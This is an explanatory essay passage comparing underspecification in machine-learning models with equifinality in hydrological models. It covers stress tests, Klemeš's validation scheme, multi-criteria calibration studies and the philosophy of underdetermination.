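A *stratified* test divides the ordinary test data into groups and scores each group separately, as in the experiment that compared accuracy across skin types. It can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the overall average. If a network is right for 60% of the patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 82% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still almost 80%. But scores for small groups are unreliable. The smallest skin-type group that D'Amour and colleagues analysed had 109 pictures, and the largest had 2,619. With a true accuracy of 80%, chance would typically move the score by about 4 percentage points in the smallest group and by less than 1 point in the largest.

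A *shifted* test scores the network on data that differ from the training data in a known way. Developers can alter existing inputs, as with the pixelated ImageNet pictures, or collect new ones, as with the retinal photographs from a camera not used for the training data. The test shows whether average performance drops, but little about why.

A *contrastive* test changes one thing about a single input and compares the outputs. The sentences in which a doctor, a man or a woman is walking are an example. Contrastive tests can show what a network responds to. They often don't need a correct label, only a decision about how the output should change. But a network that gives every input the same output would pass many of them, so developers still need to measure performance on held-out data.

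The requirement may be debatable. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the blood tests they removed in their kidney experiment contain information about the patient. Some change in the predicted risk could therefore be correct.

### Klemeš's tests for river models

Hydrologists have had a comparable scheme since the 1980s. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed tests that become harder as the model's task does.

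| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Intended use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a river's record | The rest of that record | The same catchment in a similar climate |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | Another catchment in the region | A catchment without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years, or the reverse | The same catchment in a changed climate |
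| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in one catchment | Dry years in another, or the reverse | A catchment without a gauge in a changed climate |

A split-sample test can catch parameters that fit quirks in the calibration years' data, such as a badly measured storm. A proxy-basin test can catch parameters that compensate for a peculiarity of one catchment, such as water that passes beneath its gauge. The differential test is designed to catch parameters that work together only in one climate. Runs A and B, the invented runs with different soil stores, could both pass a split-sample test if the soil never dried out, but a drought in the test years would distinguish them.

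The split-sample test is close to what machine-learning researchers call held-out performance, and the other three are shifted tests. None of the four is contrastive, but hydrologists also run contrastive tests, such as Wi and Steinschneider's warming experiment.

Klemeš designed his scheme to test how a model performs in conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use. He considered passing every test necessary for a model to be adequate, but not sufficient.

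### Do the two fields follow this advice?

Pool, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality*, write that some of the most widely applied frameworks for testing hydrological models are based on Klemeš's scheme. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, tested three models on 216 Australian catchments, using every possible combination of calibration and test periods rather than a single split.

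However, hydrologists usually apply these tests to discharge alone, and Ruzzante and colleagues found that some developers still do not report a clear split. Beven complains that researchers who apply deep learning to rivers have not routinely examined closely whether the results are fit for their purpose.

In machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues reported in 2020 that stress tests were becoming part of the standard of evidence in medicine, economics and other applied fields. Some reporting standards for medical AI already required tests on shifted data. Two of the 2026 ensemble papers described earlier also tested networks on corrupted images and on differently linked parts of a data set. But D'Amour and colleagues want developers to build tests around the requirements of each application, which is more work than running a standard benchmark.

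They also want researchers to test several seeds before drawing conclusions about a design. Their five copies of BERT differed only in seed, yet overall scores on a test of social stereotypes spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the test's public ranking spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data. A stress-test result therefore describes one trained network, and a developer who retrains it has to test it again.

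### Nine parameter sets out of 10,000

Extra observations can rule out some of the models that already fit. Kelleher, McGlynn and Wagener (2017) tried this in *Characterizing and reducing equifinality by constraining a distributed catchment model*. They studied Stringer Creek, a snowy forest catchment of 5.5 square kilometres in Montana, using a model that divides the land into cells 10 metres across and has 53 adjustable parameters. They ran the model with 10,000 randomly drawn parameter sets.

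They then applied eleven tests, beginning with inexpensive, widely available information. The first two use regional data, the next two use local knowledge of the catchment, and the other seven compare the model with measured discharge and with the water stored as snow at two stations. The table shows how many sets pass each test on its own and how many remain when the tests are applied in sequence.

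| Requirement | Pass this test alone | Left after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 20–70% of rain and snow becomes discharge | 8,647 | 8,647 |
| Potential evapotranspiration is 0.33–1.21 times rain and snow | 8,086 | 7,383 |
| Annual evapotranspiration is 300–650 mm | 7,316 | 5,829 |
| Average depth of the water table is plausible | 6,286 | 3,574 |
| NSE for discharge is above 0.6 | 6,728 | 2,266 |
| NSE for snow is above 0.8 | 9,511 | 2,189 |
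| Share of rain and snow that becomes discharge is within 20% of the measured share | 5,150 | 1,304 |
| Drop from high to moderate flows is within 30% | 5,194 | 877 |
| Peak flow is within 35% | 626 | 28 |
| Date of the peak is within 12 days | 7,099 | 26 |
| Total stored snow is within 20% | 4,430 | 9 |

The peak-flow test removed 849 of the 877 parameter sets that had reached it. The snow NSE test removed few, because more than 95% of the original sets passed it. Kelleher and colleagues think the weather data determine the simulated snow more than the parameters do. An extra observation can narrow the choice only if the candidate models predict different values for it.

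The last nine sets still described the catchment differently. During snowmelt, their simulated water tables differed by more than 20 cm over 64% of the catchment, in soil only 1 m deep. Researchers who knew the site expected the water table to reach the surface on less than 5% of the land. Four of the nine sets exceeded 5%, one of them reaching 24%. The other five stayed below 5%, and in four of those the water table never reached the surface anywhere during the snowmelt season. Kelleher and colleagues judged these four consistent with what the field researchers had seen.

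The study also included a mild differential test, because the calibration year was wet and the year before it was dry. In the dry year, the nine sets had an NSE of 0.65 to 0.82 at the same gauge, so they did not fail when conditions changed. However, a single dry year is weak evidence about a drier climate.

All nine sets also underestimated the peak flow, placed it too early and overestimated the snow. They passed because the limits were wide enough to allow these errors. Kelleher and colleagues had left the limits on peak flow wide in case the measurement was wrong.

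Few sets remained partly because only 10,000 were drawn. At the same rate, a million draws would have left about 900. Keeping 0.09% of the sets is equivalent to keeping about 88% of the range of each of the 53 parameters, and many ranges did remain wide. Kelleher and colleagues accept that 10,000 draws cannot fully explore so many parameters, and present the study as a demonstration of the method.

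### When no parameter set fits both

Many hydrologists expect a second kind of data to narrow a model's predictions, because fewer parameter sets should fit both discharge and evapotranspiration than fit either one alone. Pool and colleagues, who had also expected this, tested it with SIMHYD, the seven-parameter model that Khatami and colleagues used for their flux maps.

For each of twelve Australian catchments, they drew 100,000 parameter sets. They kept the 100 best for discharge, the 100 best for evapotranspiration and the 100 best on a combined score:

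combined score = 1 − √[ (1 − discharge score)² + (1 − evapotranspiration score)² ]

A perfect fit scores 1 on each. The evapotranspiration score ignores errors in the overall amount because satellites and measuring towers often measure that amount inaccurately, though they measure its pattern over time more reliably.

Adding evapotranspiration widened the average range of simulated discharge in 11 of the 12 catchments. The flux maps, which show how much water reaches the river by each route, also became less certain in 10 catchments. In the Litchfield catchment, the 100 sets chosen on discharge alone covered 14% of the map, and those chosen on the combined score covered 41%.

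The reason seems to be that the two groups of good parameter sets did not overlap. Pool and colleagues could see the separation in eleven catchments by plotting just two parameters, and in the twelfth by plotting three. In many catchments, the model routed water to the river mainly through the soil and groundwater when it used the sets that fitted discharge, but routed much more of it over the surface when it used those that fitted evapotranspiration.

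Ranking sets by a combined score always gives a best 100, even if none of them fits either kind of data well. Suppose one set scores 0.8 for discharge and 0.4 for evapotranspiration, and another scores 0.65 for both. Their combined scores are 0.37 and 0.51, so the second set ranks higher, although it may not be among the best for either. In the study, such compromises were scattered across and between the two groups, so their predictions varied more.

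Adding evapotranspiration to the calibration greatly improved the fit to evapotranspiration and only slightly worsened the fit to discharge. Pool and colleagues write that they would have concluded from these scores alone that the model had become more realistic.

If they had required every set to be among the best 100 for both kinds of data, none would have passed. They suspect that other researchers have had this result, changed their studies until some sets passed, and never reported the original result. An empty result is useful because it can count against the whole model, as it does when no run stays within the limits of acceptability.

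The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated rankings of 100,000 sets would share, on average, only 0.1 sets in their top 100s. The clear separation of the two groups is stronger evidence. So is the pattern in eight catchments, where sets that did better on discharge tended to do worse on evapotranspiration. A looser threshold might have made the groups overlap, but it would have let in poorer fits.

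Pool and colleagues got similar results from satellite data and from towers on the ground, so they doubt that bad evapotranspiration data are the cause. Gauging errors also seem unlikely, because they would probably differ from river to river, and the problem occurred in all twelve catchments. The researchers think the likely cause is SIMHYD's structure, perhaps its soil store, but say they would need a more targeted analysis to find the fault. In earlier studies of other models, extra data on the water table narrowed the range of simulated discharge in a Catalan catchment and widened it in a Norwegian one.

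Kelleher and colleagues required each parameter set to pass every test separately, so each added test could only remove sets, and together the tests could have removed them all. Modellers who combine several kinds of data into one score can miss that no set fits every kind well, unless they also check the fit to each kind separately.

### A test used for choosing becomes part of the fitting

If a developer uses a stress test to choose a network, the chosen network's score on that test tends to overstate how well it will perform. Suppose ten networks would each classify 80% of photographs from a new camera correctly in the long run. On a test of 287 photographs, the size of the unfamiliar-camera test described earlier, chance would typically move each score by about 2.4 percentage points. If these chance variations were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 83.6%,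 even though no network was better than the others. Networks tested on the same photographs tend to have scores that vary together, so the overstatement would usually be smaller. A fair estimate requires testing the chosen network on further photographs that played no part in the choice.

However, data held back for testing cannot be used for fitting. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, increased the calibration period from 1 to 16 years for two models and three North American catchments. They found that calibrating on the whole record gave more robust parameters than methods that held part of it back. A modeller could do a split-sample test and then recalibrate on every year, but no unused years would remain for testing the final parameters.

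### Does passing one test predict passing another?

D'Amour and colleagues examined this with BERT networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They again fine-tuned 100 networks, all with 83.4% to 84.4% accuracy on test sentences from the kinds of text used in training.

The stress tests changed the sentences, for example by adding spelling mistakes or the meaningless phrase "and true is true". One of them, HANS, tests whether a network relies on a shortcut. In the training data, sentence pairs that share many words usually have the answer "follows", so a network can do well by counting shared words. Such a network would wrongly label "The lawyer thanked the nurse" as following from "The nurse thanked the lawyer." Most of the other tests had two versions, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with different kinds.

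The table gives rank correlations between the networks' accuracies on pairs of tests.

| Tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two versions of the antonym test | 0.8 |
| Two versions of the spelling test | 0.8 |
| Two versions of the length test | 0.3 |
| Negation and word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Negation and spelling | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Antonyms and word overlap | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Length and numerical reasoning | −0.2 |
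| HANS and each of the others | −0.1 to 0.2 |

With a correlation of 0.1, a network in the top half on one test has roughly a 53% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. A developer who picked the network that handled spelling mistakes best would therefore have learned almost nothing about how it handled HANS. With a correlation of 0.5 the chance would be about 67%, and with 0.8 about 80%.

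All these networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy. The correlations would probably be higher among models of very different quality, because stronger models would tend to do better on most tests. The low correlations make it hard to choose among near-optimal models.

The Montana tests were similarly unrelated overall. If the eleven tests were independent, multiplying their pass rates would predict that about 11 sets pass all of them, and 9 did. The comparison is rough because so few sets are involved.

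### Which conditions did nobody test?

A model's result on one stress test is a poor guide to its result on another, so developers need a test for each requirement that matters. Nobody can list every relevant shift in advance, and D'Amour and colleagues call covering the potential failures a major challenge that requires knowledge of the application. A hospital may need its model to keep working in later years, with other groups of patients and under new routines, and another hospital may have different needs.

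Historical records also limit what hydrologists can test. A differential test needs years that resemble the future climate, and the driest recorded year may be wetter than the years an engineer worries about. Conditions may also combine in new ways. For example, warm days in the record tend to be sunny, so a test on the warmest past years might not reveal the excessive water losses that Wi and Steinschneider found.

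*On (in)validating environmental models. 1. Principles for formulating a Turing‐like Test* (Beven and Lane, 2022) proposes judging whether a model is fit for a particular purpose. As in Alan Turing's test, where a person judges whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's, the verdict is qualitative. The paper's eight principles include discussing what "fit" means with the people who have a stake in the result. Beven and Lane welcome the rejection of a model because it forces modellers to look again at the model's structure or the data.

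Stating what a model is for narrows the list of tests. In one flood study that used this approach, no version of the model was acceptable over the whole range of observed discharges, but some parameter sets were acceptable for the peak flows, which the study needed. To predict how a change to the land would alter those peaks, modellers need observations that show whether the model produces the flow through the right processes, as well as a match to past peaks.

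Fitness for purpose remains subjective. People who want to use a model may accept limits that are too generous, and agreeing on the limits before seeing the model's output only partly guards against this. Even with a clear purpose, they may fail to anticipate some future conditions.

### Building the requirement into training

A developer can make the requirement part of training instead of testing many finished networks and discarding most of them. In the linear example with two identical inputs, suppose the developer knows that x₂ should not affect the answer. A penalty on w₂ then leads training to the weights (2, 0), with no loss of fit. Averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) would not achieve this, because the resulting model, (1, 1), still depends on x₂. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging near-optimal networks, some of which fail under new conditions, may do worse than choosing one carefully.

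They argue that when underspecification is the main problem, adding such a constraint should not reduce held-out performance, because the near-optimal set already contains networks that satisfy it. They give the kidney network trained without time stamps as an example, and cite Webster and colleagues, who in 2020 reduced BERT's reliance on gendered associations with little or no loss of accuracy. A requirement that conflicts with the training data does reduce held-out performance. For example, a skin-lesion network prevented from using doctors' ink marks would lose accuracy on held-out pictures that contain them, even if it became more useful in the clinic.

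It is difficult to express the requirement in a form that a training program can use. D'Amour and colleagues suggest using diagrams of cause and effect, or explanations of which features should matter, but expect the details to differ for each application. Constraining a model's structure does not always control its behaviour. In the hybrid river models of Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, the network bypassed the constraints of the physical equations by changing their parameters every day.

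Once a test of some requirement has been used in training, passing it is no longer independent evidence that the network meets the requirement. A network trained to treat "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking" alike might still respond differently to "he" and "she", so the developer would have to test it on sentences unlike those used in training.

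## Is underspecification the same problem as equifinality?

Equifinality and underspecification are nearly the same claim in different vocabularies, namely that the evidence used to choose a model does not single one out. D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification with the SIR epidemic model, which has two physically meaningful parameters and no neural network. A hydrologist could have used the same example to explain equifinality.

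Researchers in both fields also draw the same warning from the problem. *Validation and Equifinality* (2019), a chapter on environmental models, points out that models with acceptable fits to the calibration data may give different predictions under changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues' main claim is the same, but with held-out data in place of calibration data.

The two problems still appear to differ in at least five ways. A difference is one of kind if it prevents a conclusion or remedy from one field from carrying over to the other, and one of degree if it affects only how often the problem occurs or how severe it is.

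### What counts as a tie?

Beven considers two models tied when errors in the data and the equations could account for the difference between their fits. The machine-learning definition refers only to held-out error, not to errors in the data.

In practice the definitions overlap. Khatami and colleagues kept every SIMHYD run that scored within a chosen percentage of the best, and machine-learning researchers define a tie the same way. Held-out accuracy also has a margin of error. The standard ImageNet test set has 50,000 pictures, so an accuracy of 76% typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance. The 50 ResNets differed by no more than chance would explain, so they were tied partly because the test wasn't precise enough to distinguish them.

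The margins behave differently as data accumulate, but the difference is one of degree. Four times as many test pictures would halve the chance error, whereas a rain gauge that misses part of every snowfall will keep missing it however long the record. But labelled photographs can also have lasting errors. If doctors regularly mistake one disease for another, the wrong labels appear in both the training and the test data.

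### Wrong process or wrong behaviour?

Hydrologists worry that a well-fitting model may describe the catchment wrongly. This is closely connected to machine-learning researchers' worry that a network may fail in use. D'Amour and colleagues write that many applications require a predictor to capture some essential structure of the system. In medical diagnosis, for example, the predictor should rely on causes that still operate when doctors intervene.

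*Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* (Beven, 2002) describes a case in which modelling the wrong process led to wrong predictions. The advection–dispersion equation describes how a dissolved substance moves with the average flow of water and spreads out on the way. It worked well in laboratory columns of uniform soil. It predicted that pesticides that cling to soil would stay near the surface, and field samples seemed to support this, since concentrations fell rapidly with depth. But researchers later found pesticides in field drains, streams and deep groundwater.

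Rain had carried small amounts down quickly through preferential pathways in the soil, which an equation based on average velocity leaves out. Detecting this in soil samples would have required expensive, frequent sampling during storms. Anyone who had used the equation to judge whether groundwater was safe would have been misled. Beven adds that the discovery should not have been a surprise, because experimenters at Rothamsted in England had recognised such flow by 1882.

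The difference here is mostly one of emphasis, but it grows when rival models agree on every prediction that anyone needs. A developer may then have no reason to choose between two networks, while a hydrologist may still want to know how the water reached the river.

### Can measurement limit the parameters?

D'Amour and colleagues note that, besides case counts, epidemiologists who advise governments can use data on the course of infection in patients to constrain the infectious period, and data on contacts between people to constrain the transmission rate. Nobody can constrain a network's weight this way, because it has no counterpart outside the network. For individual parameters, this is a difference in kind between the two types of model.

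Measuring parameters directly is of limited help to river modellers. *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (Beven, 2012) gives the example of the Manning roughness coefficient, which represents how strongly a channel slows the water. Published values usually come from measurements at single cross-sections, but a model needs one value for a whole stretch of river with all its irregularities. The standard equation for water in unsaturated soil has a similar problem. Lorenzo Richards based it on laboratory experiments in 1931 that used air pressure to drain the soil, which kept the larger pores empty, whereas in a field those pores may contain water.

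Gharari, Gupta and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding the Information Content in the Hierarchy of Model Development Decisions* that hydrologists acknowledged decades ago that they could not infer "true" parameter values for a given model. A measurement can still rule out absurd values but often leaves a wide range of possible values.

Developers can also use outside knowledge by constraining a network's behaviour instead of its weights. For example, they might penalise a network that predicts less discharge when rainfall increases and everything else stays the same. Knowledge of the system can therefore narrow the choice of model in both fields, to varying degrees.

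### Sampling a range or retraining

In a GLUE study, the modeller states the range sampled for each parameter, so another modeller can repeat the draws or dispute the ranges. A developer who retrains a network from new random seeds can also state the procedure, but does not know how much of the set of near-optimal networks the retraining reaches.

This difference comes largely from computing time. Chiang and colleagues sampled tiny networks by drawing all the weights at random, but climate scientists cannot sample their slowest models widely. Hydrologists also tend to sample thoroughly only within one set of equations. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011) report in *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling* that developers typically implement and test only one version of a model, even if they considered others. They cite a 2004 catchment model that combined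 existing descriptions of rainfall interception, evapotranspiration, infiltration, groundwater flow and routing, with no reported trials of alternatives.

If each of those five processes had three reasonable descriptions, there would have been 3⁵, or 243, possible models. Sampling a million parameter sets for one of them would leave the other 242 untested. Researchers in both fields therefore examine only part of the set of acceptable models, and the difference is in how much of it they examine.

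### Is there a good model in the set?

D'Amour and colleagues allow that the near-optimal set may contain a credible predictor. Beven holds that any formal model of a catchment will be wrong, and that its users know this. These positions need not conflict, because they apply different standards. People can trust a credible predictor in practice without it being a true description of anything. Beven accepts that a model that is wrong in detail might reflect the main causes at work and be useful for decisions.

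It matters more whether the inputs contain enough information to determine the output. D'Amour and colleagues write that in many perception problems the inputs do. A clear photograph of a dog usually contains enough information to label it "dog". But if a storm between the rain gauges causes a flood, the rainfall record does not include that storm, and a model could predict the flood only by accident.

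This is a difference in kind because it determines which remedies can work. If one of several equally accurate networks is good, a well-chosen stress test may identify it. If no model can predict the floods from the available rainfall data, hydrologists need better data. However, the difference is between tasks, not between the two fields. Predicting kidney injury from irregular blood tests is probably more like predicting floods from a few gauges than like recognising dogs.

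### Hybrid models

The two problems are hard to separate in hybrid models. The ten versions of H2CM fitted the same observations but attributed very different shares of evaporation to plants. Gikalo and colleagues call this equifinality, but they found it by training networks repeatedly, and it also meets the definition of underspecification. Better measurements of transpiration could rule out some of the ten versions, but no measurement could directly limit their weights.

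The distinction between measurable parameters and weights also becomes less clear. In the deliberately wrong hybrid that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues built, the network changed the soil store's capacity every day, so a field measurement of the soil could not have constrained it. Whether a measurement can constrain a parameter therefore depends on what the parameter does in the model, which its name and units are not enough to establish.

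Gharari and colleagues approach the boundary from conventional river models. They divide a model into hypotheses at four levels:

- what the system includes and which quantities it conserves
- which stores it has and how they are connected
- which equation governs each flow
- what values the parameters have

They propose making the equations at the third level as unrestrictive as possible, and calibrating by searching over functions as well as parameter values. For example, instead of assuming that a store's outflow is proportional to its contents and calibrating the constant, a modeller could search over many curves that relate the two. The researchers suggest this could bridge the gap to machine learning. The stores and flows would keep their physical meaning, but the numbers that define the curves would have little more physical meaning than a network's weights.

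### What philosophers call underdetermination

Both problems are instances of a more general one, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Philosophers use this term when the evidence is compatible with several theories that cannot all be true. In 2002, Beven called equifinality a variation on underdetermination, applied to models instead of theories. In 2012, he wrote that equifinality was a generic problem in environmental modelling and "not simply a question of underdetermination".

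One reason to keep them apart is that philosophers usually discuss rival theories that all agree with the evidence, whereas Beven's models all conflict with it if someone looks closely enough. He writes that modellers could easily reject every available model, and that several survive only because the tests are less severe than they could be. Similarly, each model in a near-optimal set in machine learning usually gets some test cases wrong. In both fields, the number of models that tie depends on how much error people tolerate.

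Some philosophers have claimed that evidence can never decide between certain rival theories. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen gave an example from Newton's mechanics. One theory adds to the mechanics that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and another adds that it moves at a constant velocity. Both predict the same observable motions, so no observation of those motions could decide between them.

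Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that what a theory predicts depends on other assumptions, and that what people can observe depends on their instruments. Since these assumptions and instruments change, nobody can be sure that two theories which make the same predictions today will always do so. Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences need not have equal support. For example, magnetism in old rocks supports the theory of continental drift, and therefore also supports that theory's claim that regional climates have changed greatly, even though this claim does not predict the magnetism.

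Most of the ties in river modelling and machine learning are temporary in this sense. Later case counts can separate two epidemic models, and photographs from a second camera can separate two networks. Beven likewise expects new data to rule out some models. He suggests that modellers look for such data by running all the behavioural models, finding a quantity for which the predictions differ, and measuring it where possible. For the two invented soil stores of 30 and 40 mm, that quantity would be the discharge from the first accurately gauged storm after a long drought.

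Neural networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are the clearest example of models that no evidence could ever tell apart. This is harmless because the networks compute the same function, so neither is more correct than the other.

But even a temporary tie may not be broken in time to help. Engineers have to design a flood wall before they observe the floods it must withstand, and nobody can go back and measure a 1950 storm that missed every gauge. New ties can also replace old ones when hydrologists add processes, and with them parameters, to make a model more realistic. Laudan and Leplin's argument gives a reason to doubt that any particular tie is permanent, but it does not imply that a modeller will ever be free of ties.

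### Why a match does not verify a model

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz applied related arguments to computer models in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the Earth sciences* (1994). They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true. They argued that models of natural systems cannot be verified because these systems are open, meaning that influences the modeller has not fully measured can always affect them.

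A match between a model and the data does not show that the model is true, because a different model could match them equally well. Both invented soil stores sent 20 mm to the river in the first storm, so observing 20 mm does not prove that the store holds 30 mm. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is a fallacy that logicians call affirming the consequent.

Oreskes and colleagues did allow that a match can confirm a model, in the sense of giving it some support. As Beven summarises their view, this support is conditional and may depend on errors in the model's structure, on how the modeller calibrated it, and on the period of data used to test it.

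A held-out test in machine learning can establish something more definite, because it estimates average performance on data from the same source, and that estimate holds whatever features the network uses. Oreskes and colleagues' argument applies once a developer infers from the score that the network relies on the right features, or that it will work at another hospital. River modellers usually lack even the limited guarantee about average performance, because the next ten years are not a random sample of the past.

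### Multiple working hypotheses

If a good match cannot verify a model, a modeller can still compare it with alternatives. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia recommend developing several explanations and testing them against one another, a method the geologist Thomas Chamberlin described in 1890. They report that in several comparison projects, models that described the same processes quite differently often predicted streamflow with about the same accuracy.

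They regard a catchment model as a set of hypotheses, such as one about how snow melts and another about how groundwater reaches the river. A score for the whole model does not test these hypotheses separately, because the parts affect one another. They therefore propose building models from interchangeable parts, changing one part at a time, and comparing the results with several kinds of data. In 2003 and 2007, two research groups had each added groundwater to an existing land-surface model in different ways. Neither group evaluated alternatives, so it is hard to judge which addition was better.

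Clark and colleagues leave open whether a single correct model of catchments exists. The large number of models might mean that there is no such model, or that current data cannot identify it. Beven's group published a comment on their proposal. In *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al* (2012), Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia welcomed the group's agreement with much of what they had written, then expanded on their criticism of GLUE.

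Both groups treat models as hypotheses and have difficulty testing them. Beven argues that no existing method deals adequately with epistemic error in such tests. Calibration can also hide a bad part of a model because, as Gharari and colleagues note, it usually masks the mismatches that a poor hypothesis would otherwise produce.

Modellers may also drop a hypothesis without testing it. Beven recalled in 2002 that some earlier climate models had predicted greenhouse gases might bring on the next ice age sooner. These models were no longer part of the consensus, and he asked whether scientists had rejected them for good reasons or "merely quietly forgotten" them.

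### Is equifinality a form of relativism?

Beven wrote in 2002 that his approach combined elements of relativism with other philosophies, while still allowing modellers to aim for a realistic description. Philippe Baveye responded in 2004 with the commentary *The emergence of a new kind of relativism in environmental modelling* and invited him to explain the word. Relativism would be a serious charge if it meant that every description of a river was as good as any other, because no observation could then be evidence against a model.

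Beven (2004), in *Reply to 'The emergence of a new kind of relativism'*, accepted the label but gave it a narrower meaning. He concluded that although modellers work as pragmatic realists, environmental modelling is necessarily relativist because it is "operator dependent", meaning that the result depends partly on the modeller's choices. Millington (2007), in *Relativism in Environmental Simulation Modelling*, quotes Beven's list of five such choices. The last column of the table shows similar choices made by developers of neural networks.

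| Choice | In a river model | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which processes to include and how to represent them | The architecture |
| Possible values | The range or distribution of each parameter | The distribution of the starting weights |
| Input data | How to represent rainfall and its errors | Which data to collect and how to clean them |
| Evaluation | Which scores, measurements and years to use | Which scores and test sets to use |
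| Future use | Which scenarios of climate or land use to run | Which conditions to prepare for |

This is a weak form of relativism. Once a modeller has fixed the data and the limits of acceptability, their preferences no longer affect which runs pass. The catchment model that failed 10 of its 13 limits in 1996 fails for everyone who accepts those limits and data. People who disagree can say which limit or measurement they reject, and others can examine their reasons.

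Baveye's worry is more serious if modellers change their choices after seeing the results, for example by widening the limits until a model passes. Millington warns that an extreme relativism, in which nobody can separate a model from its builder, would make validation impossible. He prefers the view of Kleindorfer and colleagues that modellers should make a model credible enough for people to discuss meaningfully whether it is warranted.

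People can have such a discussion only if they know which choices matter. A hydrologist who sets a parameter's range usually knows that it may affect the predictions. Machine learning developers often choose the distribution of starting weights, or the size of the training steps, only because it makes training run smoothly. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that these choices can change how a network behaves in use, even when its performance on held-out data stays the same.
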